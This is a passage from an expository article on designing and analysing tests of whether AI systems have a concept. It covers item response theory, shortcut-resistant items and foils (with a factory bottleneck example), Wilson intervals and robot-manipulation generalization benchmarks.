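They also concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Another of their tasks asks the model to name a certain note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A solver that represents the melody as a pattern of intervals can start from any note. One that has stored it only in the usual key needs the extra step of transposing the note. The question is harder for the second solver because it lacks the more abstract idea, and no control could remove that difficulty without also removing what the test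 was meant to detect.

### Human scores on the same items

Human scores can show whether a change made questions faulty or harder in general. Hodel and West used them to check that their puzzles were valid, not as a standard for GPT-3 to reach. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in digit matrices, people did slightly better, so the new puzzles were evidently sound. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people did significantly worse on puzzles with two-letter steps than on those with one-letter steps, so a model that also does worse on the two-letter puzzles does not necessarily lack a concept that people have.

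A steady human score doesn't prove that a change was easy for a model. People read a coloured grid at a glance, while a language model may receive it as rows of digits. The mismatch can also go the other way. People scored 43% on the text matrices, while models did better on them than on pictures.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that experimenters often give people instructions or examples that models do not get, which lowers the demands on people. Lewis and Mitchell's participants saw a worked example first, while the main prompt for the models had none. But when the researchers also tried a prompt with an example, based on the human instructions, the models did worse. The missing example therefore probably does not explain the gap between people and models in that study.

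### Why percentage points can mislead

A drop in percentage points depends on the solver's starting accuracy, because accuracy has little room to change near 0% or 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. For an accuracy p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The table applies log-odds to Long and colleagues' results on the scrambled alphabet, when the step between letters grew from one place to two.

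| Model | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 1.19 |
| Kimi-K3 | 5.2 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.3 | 29.2 | 1.22 |

The larger step barely lowered GPT-5.4's score in percentage points but sharply lowered GLM-5.3's. The two drops are nearly equal in log-odds, because GPT-5.4's errors roughly tripled, from 5 to 16 in 600 puzzles. GPT-5.4's log-odds figure is imprecise with so few errors, but it shows that subtracting points and subtracting log-odds can lead to different conclusions.

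### Item response theory

Item response theory, which educational testers use to compare exams and students, puts solvers and questions on a single log-odds scale. Its simplest form, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. To estimate the difficulties, the tester gives the questions to many other models and finds the values that best fit their right and wrong answers. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The original and changed questions must be on the same scale, which they are if the same models answer both.

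Suppose a model has an ability of 1, the original questions have a difficulty of −1, and the changed ones have a difficulty of 0.5.

- On the original questions, the expected accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.
- On the changed questions, it is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%.
- If the model scores 40%, difficulty accounts for 26 of the 48 points it lost, and 22 points remain to be explained.

With 100 changed questions, the margin of error on the 40% is about ten points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the remainder. The model did as badly as if the difficulty had been 1.4 instead of 0.5.

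The same reasoning gives a rough expected score for GLM-5.3. The other four models lost about 0.5 in log-odds on average. GLM-5.3 started at 58.67%, so the same loss would bring it to about 46%, but it scored 29.5%, about 17 points lower. Both sets of puzzles need the same concepts, so this gap is better evidence of some other weakness, such as trouble measuring the step, than of a missing concept. The estimate depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. With GPT-5.4 as the only reference, the expected score would be 30%, almost the same as GLM-5.3's actual score.

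A more serious weakness is that the other models may lack the concept too. In the worked example, suppose they all did as badly on the changed questions as the tested model. The estimated difficulty would rise to 1.4, the expected accuracy would fall to 40%, and the unexplained drop would be zero. The method would have counted the missing concept as difficulty. Adding people or models trained on the concept to the reference group would help, because some of the group would then succeed by using the concept. Adding more models similar to those already in the group would not solve the problem.

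### Training on one difficulty and testing on another

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how far training carries over when difficulty changes. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks, based on answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark on a public leaderboard. They then divided each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. To check these estimates, they tested newer models that had not contributed to them, and accuracy fell steadily from the easy bins to the hard ones.

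They then trained seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance from the training bin, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly did not.

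A system may therefore transfer poorly to a concept test that is much harder or easier than its training material, even if the concept stays the same. The difficulty gap may not be the only cause, though. In a varied benchmark, the hard questions may come from different tasks or subjects than the easy ones, so a change in difficulty may also change the rule or the material.

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with measures researchers often use as stand-ins for human difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. For answer length, the correlation reached 0.56 in MATH but was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. They conclude that models and people find different things hard. The evidence for this is indirect because school grades, expert ratings and lengths don't measure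 how often people actually succeed. The results are better evidence against guessing difficulty from a question's appearance.

### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

Difficulty can be estimated without using other models' answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of particular fields. The researchers had a language model use these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, with levels from 0 to 5 or above. They could then estimate a model's ability on each scale from its answers. If a question demands level 4 on one scale and a model's ability on that scale is only 2, the model will probably fail, even if it meets the question's other demands.

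Three of their measures concern difficulty that has little to do with any ability:

- volume, or how much work a question contains;
- atypicality, or how unlike familiar questions it is;
- unguessability, or how hard it is to get right by chance.

A question that requires ten easy additions is harder than one that requires a single addition, because all ten have to be right, but it takes no more skill with numbers. A tester could use these ratings to choose control items that match the test items in everything except the concept. The ratings also predicted which new questions a model would answer correctly, and did so better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

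Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* combines such ratings with people's success rates on each question, adjusted to estimate how the world's population would do. *Beyond Scores* is more detailed, using a language model to list the particular mathematical facts and thinking skills each question needs, while ignoring the question's difficulty.

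Ratings of the abilities a question needs can separate those abilities only if questions differ in which ones they need. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) assembled about 20,000 questions and found that demanding ones tend to need many abilities at once. The ratings were so strongly correlated that the study had to merge some abilities into broader groups. It also dropped the scales for attention and for remembering to do something later, because the raters did not agree on them.

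None of the 18 original scales covers a concept as narrow as "inside" or "same". To isolate such a concept, a tester would have to write a scale for it and find questions that differ on that scale but match on the others.

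## Building a three-level test, with a worked example

For a concept as narrow as "inside", a tester has to write most of the questions from scratch. The idea that the slowest stage limits the whole process is a convenient example. The test described here is only an illustration, and no system has taken it.

The start item describes a factory in which every product passes through three stages, one after another. The stages can handle 40, 25 and 60 units an hour. How many finished units an hour can the factory produce in the long run? The answer is 25, because the second stage cannot pass on more than that, however fast the others are. Each level then makes a different kind of change:

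- **Level 1** changes the numbers and their order. The stages handle 70, 55 and 30 units an hour, so the answer is 30.
- **Level 2** changes the structure. The first stage handles 40 units an hour, the second has two machines side by side that handle 15 each, and the third handles 60. The second stage can handle 30 in total, so the answer is 30.
- **Level 3** changes the subject. Data crosses three network links in turn, with capacities of 100, 20 and 50 megabits a second, and gets through at 20.

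The test also needs a foil, a problem that resembles the real cases but has to be solved differently. Suppose a signal crosses three links that delay it by 10, 20 and 5 milliseconds, and the solver has to give the total delay. One link is slower than the others, as in the real cases, but it does not determine the answer by itself. The answer is the sum of the three delays, 35 milliseconds.

If stage i has machines with capacities rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and so on, the factory's output is

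output = minᵢ (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + …).

For the level-2 item, this is min(40, 15 + 15, 60) = 30.

### Listing the shortcuts before writing the items

Anna Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, advises testers to work out what other strategies could lead to the right answer, because that helps them write items on which those strategies fail. At least four shortcuts solve the start item:

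- pick the smallest number;
- pick the second number;
- add up any equal numbers, then pick the smallest result;
- find the slowest stage and give its number, whatever the question asks.

The table shows what each shortcut would answer, with wrong answers in bold. The last two rows are extra items.

| Item | Correct | Smallest number | Second number | Add equal numbers | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
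| Start: 40, 25, 60 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Level 1: 70, 55, 30 | 30 | 30 | **55** | 30 | 30 |
| Level 2: 40, 15 beside 15, 60 | 30 | **15** | **15** | 30 | 30 |
| Level 3: links of 100, 20, 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Foil: delays of 10, 20, 5 | 35 | **5** | **20** | **5** | **20** |
| Extra level 2: 40, 10 beside 20, 60 | 30 | **10** | **10** | **10** | 30 |
| Extra level 3: links of 100, 10 beside 30, 50 | 40 | **10** | **10** | **10** | 40 |

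The table shows a weakness in the first draft of the test. All four shortcuts solve the network item, so passing it is hardly better evidence of the concept than passing the start item. A system that always picks the second number would even pass level 3 while failing level 1. Three of the shortcuts fail on the extra network item, and the fourth fails on the foil.

The extra network item changes both the subject and the structure, so a system could fail it because of either change. The tester should therefore keep the plain network item too. If a system solves the plain network item and the factory item with machines side by side, but fails the extra network item, where the links are side by side, it has difficulty combining the two changes.

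In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) also began with the shortcuts. In their test, a system judges whether one sentence implies another. The sentences about doctors and lawyers, on which 100 copies of BERT scored so differently, come from this test. They named three shortcuts. The broadest is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. Four systems that did well on an ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Guessing would give 50%, so scores that low suggest the systems were following the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions,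 so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain the errors.

Wrong answers to the factory items are informative in the same way. A system that answers 15 to the level-2 item has probably picked the smallest number, while one that answers 130 has added all the numbers. Teachers use this idea in concept inventories, which test basic understanding rather than calculation. According to *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026), the wrong options in such a test correspond to common conceptual mistakes.

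No list of shortcuts is complete. Melanie Mitchell describes an example from psychology in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. They had ruled out several simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first group disputed this, and a replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

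### Trying the items on people

Next, the tester has people solve the items and explain their answers. If several people answer 15 to the level-2 item, they may have read "two machines of 15" as two machines that handle 15 units between them, in which case the tester should write "15 each". A network engineer might object to the extra level-3 item because a single download does not always use two links at once. The item then has to state that the data can be split between both links.

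*Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) lists four requirements for each item in a test of physics students:

- it matches the goals of the assessment;
- it meets statistical standards;
- it works well in interviews with students and instructors;
- it produces wrong answers that make sense.

The study found that seemingly minor changes in wording could greatly alter the students' reasoning. Interviews are useful for the factory test too, since a person can get 25 just by picking the smallest number. To check that an item requires the concept, the tester can ask what would happen if the third stage became twice as fast. Someone who understands the start item will say that nothing would change.

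The tester then adds control items. One could describe the same factory and ask how many units the first stage handles in two hours, which takes reading and arithmetic but not the concept. Another could remove information that the solver needs. Ivanova describes a test of common sense in which researchers deleted the first half of sentences, leaving no basis for preferring one answer to the other. Language models still chose the expected answer more often than chance. In the factory test, the tester could list machines of 40, 15, 15 and 60 without giving their arrangement. If a system still answers 30 without asking or stating an assumption, its success on the original item is weak evidence that it used the arrangement. The tester could check this directly with a twin item that puts all four machines in a row, where the answer is 15.

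### Items written by hand or by a program

A program can produce factory items quickly. It generates a layout and some capacities, then computes the correct output with the formula and the answer each listed shortcut would give. It discards any item that any of the first three shortcuts gets right. The fourth shortcut fails only on foils, which need separate templates.

The program can only produce kinds of tasks that its author thought of, which is also true of the generator behind ConceptARC-100. As with the phone-call template, a system could pass by learning the formula. Handwritten tasks can go further. With the original factory, the tester could ask:

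- how fast unfinished products pile up in front of the second stage (15 an hour);
- what the output becomes if the second stage doubles its speed (40, not 50);
- how long 100 units take once the factory is running steadily (four hours).

Another good pair of questions uses minutes instead of rates. The three stages take 4, 12 and 6 minutes per unit. Long-run output is five units an hour, because the slowest stage takes 12 minutes per unit. One unit takes 22 minutes to pass through an empty factory, which is the sum of the three times. Both questions use the same factory and numbers, but only the first can be answered from the slowest stage alone.

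Handwritten items can have shortcuts too. Ivanova gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of fewer than 300 questions written by researchers. One of them states that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and asks what is too small. More than 10% of the questions could be solved by simple word associations, such as the one between "racecar" and "fast". A successor, WinoGrande, collected thousands of questions from online workers and automatically filtered out many of these associations. Models did substantially worse on the filtered set, but it contained typing errors and dubious assumptions, such as that someone good at mathematics is probably a professor.

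Of the 445 tests of language models reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 43.3% included new handwritten items and 31.2% included items generated by language models. Ivanova warns that items written by a model may resemble its training data, or contain patterns that make them easier for that model. For the factory test, it is sensible to write the tasks and subjects by hand and use an ordinary program to vary the numbers.

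### Keeping the items new

To avoid contamination, the tester should keep some items private or generate new ones for each test. Mitchell recounts that Chollet withheld 200 of his 1,000 ARC puzzles. However, secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to check. *SQBench* (2026), a test of office work with hidden tasks, acknowledges that outsiders have limited means of inspecting its prompts and scoring. Private items also stop being fully private once the tester sends them to a company's model over the internet.

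Generating new numbers takes less work but gives less protection against models trained on the test. If the program is public, developers can train a model on millions of its factory items, and new items from it will measure only how well the model learned that program. The tester could publish the program and a few sample tasks, keep the other tasks and subjects private, and release each batch after using it. Outsiders could then check the old items, while the next batch would still contain unfamiliar tasks.

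### Fixing the scoring in advance

The tester should decide how to score the answers before seeing any results. The rules need to state whether "25 an hour" and "25" both count, how many attempts each system gets, whether it may run programs, and what happens to an item found to be faulty. If a task has several variants, the tester also has to choose what share of them a system must solve to pass.

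Otherwise the tester could choose, even unintentionally, the rule that gives the most interesting result. The rules should also list the planned comparisons. Four systems, three levels and a set of foils allow 24 comparisons between two systems on the same part of the test. Even if all the systems were equally good, on average about one of those comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the tests they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

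### Counting tasks rather than items

Suppose the test has ten level-2 tasks, and one system solves five and another solves eight. The usual error bar, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with so few tasks. If a system solved all ten, the bar would have no width, as if the system could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For a share p of n tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is

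(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Tasks solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 40 | 35% to 65% |
| 32 of 40 | 65% to 90% |

The intervals for five and eight out of ten overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference is due to chance, so it is better to examine the difference directly. If both systems had a 65% chance of solving each task, they would still differ by three or more tasks about 24% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that one system is better. With 40 tasks and the same success rates, the intervals would no longer overlap, but the gap between them would be small.

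Adding more variants of the same ten tasks helps much less than adding tasks. A system that understands one variant will usually solve the others, so they provide little new information. If n items come in groups of m, and the results of two items in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the items are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten tasks of 50 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 items are worth about 20. A score of 70% then has a margin of error of about 20 points, although a calculation that treats the items as independent would give four. Fifty tasks with ten variants each are worth about 91 independent items, which reduces the margin to nine points.

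In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled once he accounted for the correlation between questions about the same passage, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. His correction needs many groups of questions to work well, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives misleading intervals when data are scarce. For a small test, a simple solution is to mark each task as passed or failed and compute the Wilson interval over tasks.

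The number of subjects matters for the same reason. If level 3 uses only computer networks, a good score may reflect familiarity with networks, and more network questions will not change that. The uncertainty in a level-3 score has roughly three parts:

variance = σ²(subjects)/D + σ²(tasks)/T + σ²(items)/N,

where D, T and N are the numbers of subjects, tasks and items. More items reduce only the last part. The tester could add a road with a narrow tunnel, a clinic where patients queue for a scan, and a publisher whose books need editing, typesetting and printing.

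Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar pattern in tests of AI agents. They measured how reliably a test ranks models across varied tasks, on a scale where 1 means chance and the choice of test have no influence. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 when the tasks came from a single benchmark and 0.75 when they were spread over nine. These figures are for ranking agents and would not carry over to a concept test, but the reason for spreading tasks over several subjects still applies.

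### Reading the scores of four invented systems

Suppose the finished test has 40 variants of the start item at level 1, 40 different factory tasks at level 2, and 40 tasks at level 3, five in each of eight subjects. Half of the level-3 tasks are plain chains, and the other half have parts side by side. The test also includes 40 foils. The scores in the table are invented.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Foils |
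|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 6 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 38 | 36 | 13 | 35 |
| C | 17 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| D | 40 | 38 | 37 | 3 |

System A probably picks the smallest number. The tester can confirm this by checking that most of A's wrong answers at level 2 are the smallest number in the question. The same shortcut solves the 20 plain chains at level 3, so A's score there may not show partial transfer. If A solved 19 of those chains and none of the other 20 tasks, the shortcut alone would explain its score.

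System B seems to have the concept for factories but not for other subjects. This reading holds only if B also answers nearly all of the level-3 control items correctly. Otherwise, the new subjects may be too hard for it. The tester should also look at each subject separately, because 13 correct answers could mean full marks in two subjects and almost nothing in the other six.

System C passes level 3 and fails level 1, which would be impossible if each level included the one below. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the Wilson intervals are 29% to 58% for level 1 and 77% to 96% for level 3. A shortcut also seems unlikely, because C did well on the foils. The tester might find that the level-1 items use awkward decimals, such as 31.4 and 31.25, while the other levels use whole numbers. Suppose C is then asked for the smallest of the same decimals, with no factory in the question, and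 gets only 19 of 40 right. The problem would be that C struggles to compare decimals, and its scores at levels 2 and 3 would remain good evidence that it has the concept.

System D has the highest score at every level but fails the foils. If it usually answers 20 to the delay question, it applies the idea of a slowest stage wherever it sees a chain. As a control, the tester could ask D for 10 + 20 + 5 directly, to check that it can add. Part of having a concept is recognising where it doesn't apply, so D's understanding is incomplete. A tester without foils would have judged D the best of the four systems.

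Scores from real systems are rarely this clear. A system may use a shortcut on some items and the concept on others, so its wrong answers will fit several explanations.

### Physical tasks

The same discipline is useful in robotics, where trials are slow and it is especially costly to change several things at once. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, introduced STAR-Gen, a system for classifying changes to a robot's task. They begin with a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and sort each change by what it affects:

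- a visual change alters what the camera shows at the start, such as the colour of the plate;
- a semantic change alters the instruction, for example to "put the orange object on the plate";
- a behavioural change alters the movements needed, for example because the object is heavier.

A change can belong to more than one of these types, which gives seven combinations. Gao and colleagues divide these further into 22 axes, such as camera viewpoint or the shape of an object. Each test makes a single change. Going from "pick up plate" to "push the cup" would not qualify, because it changes both the action and the object.

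A colour change that doesn't affect the robot's movements resembles a level-1 change. "Put carrot in sink" is closer to level 2, because the robot has to reach a new goal with the same kind of objects. STAR-Gen classifies changes to tasks rather than concepts, so it has no close equivalent of level 3.

Gao and colleagues tested three openly available models on four base tasks and 55 altered versions. Each model had five trials on each task, making 885 trials in all. A trial ended when the robot succeeded, reached a dangerous or hopeless state, or had taken 100 steps. The models did poorly on most axes and were mostly weak on semantic changes, even though they were built on language models.

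Five trials are too few to measure performance precisely in any single condition. Even five successes out of five give a Wilson interval of 57% to 100%, so the results for whole axes are more informative. Gao and colleagues also checked whether models that did well on one axis did well on others of the same type. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual axes but −0.07 among semantic ones. A single "semantic" score would therefore combine abilities that are not correlated, such as recognising an object from its colour and coping with a rephrased instruction. These correlations are rough because only a few models were compared.

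Whether a change is new to a robot also depends on the data it was trained on. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) builds on STAR-Gen by comparing each test task with the training demonstrations to judge whether the task's appearance or required movements are new. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tests the same base tasks unchanged, with one change, and with several changes combined, much as the factory test separates a new subject from a new structure.

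Simulation makes it possible to run far more tests. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 10,030 tasks, generated by applying seven kinds of change to an existing set. Many share a base task, so together they provide less evidence than 10,030 independent tasks would.

Robot tests need foils too, because a robot can succeed by repeating movements from its training. *APT* (2026) describes LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with two versions that a robot fails if it replays its old movements. One version swaps the positions of the objects and keeps the instruction, and the other keeps the scene and names a different object.

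Such foils also help detect when a robot succeeds without using its instructions. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), changes to the scene affected one family of models, ACT, but changes to the instruction hardly did. The models may have understood the new wording, or they may have ignored the instructions altogether. Naming a different object in the same scene separates these explanations, because a robot that ignores the instruction will still reach for the original object.
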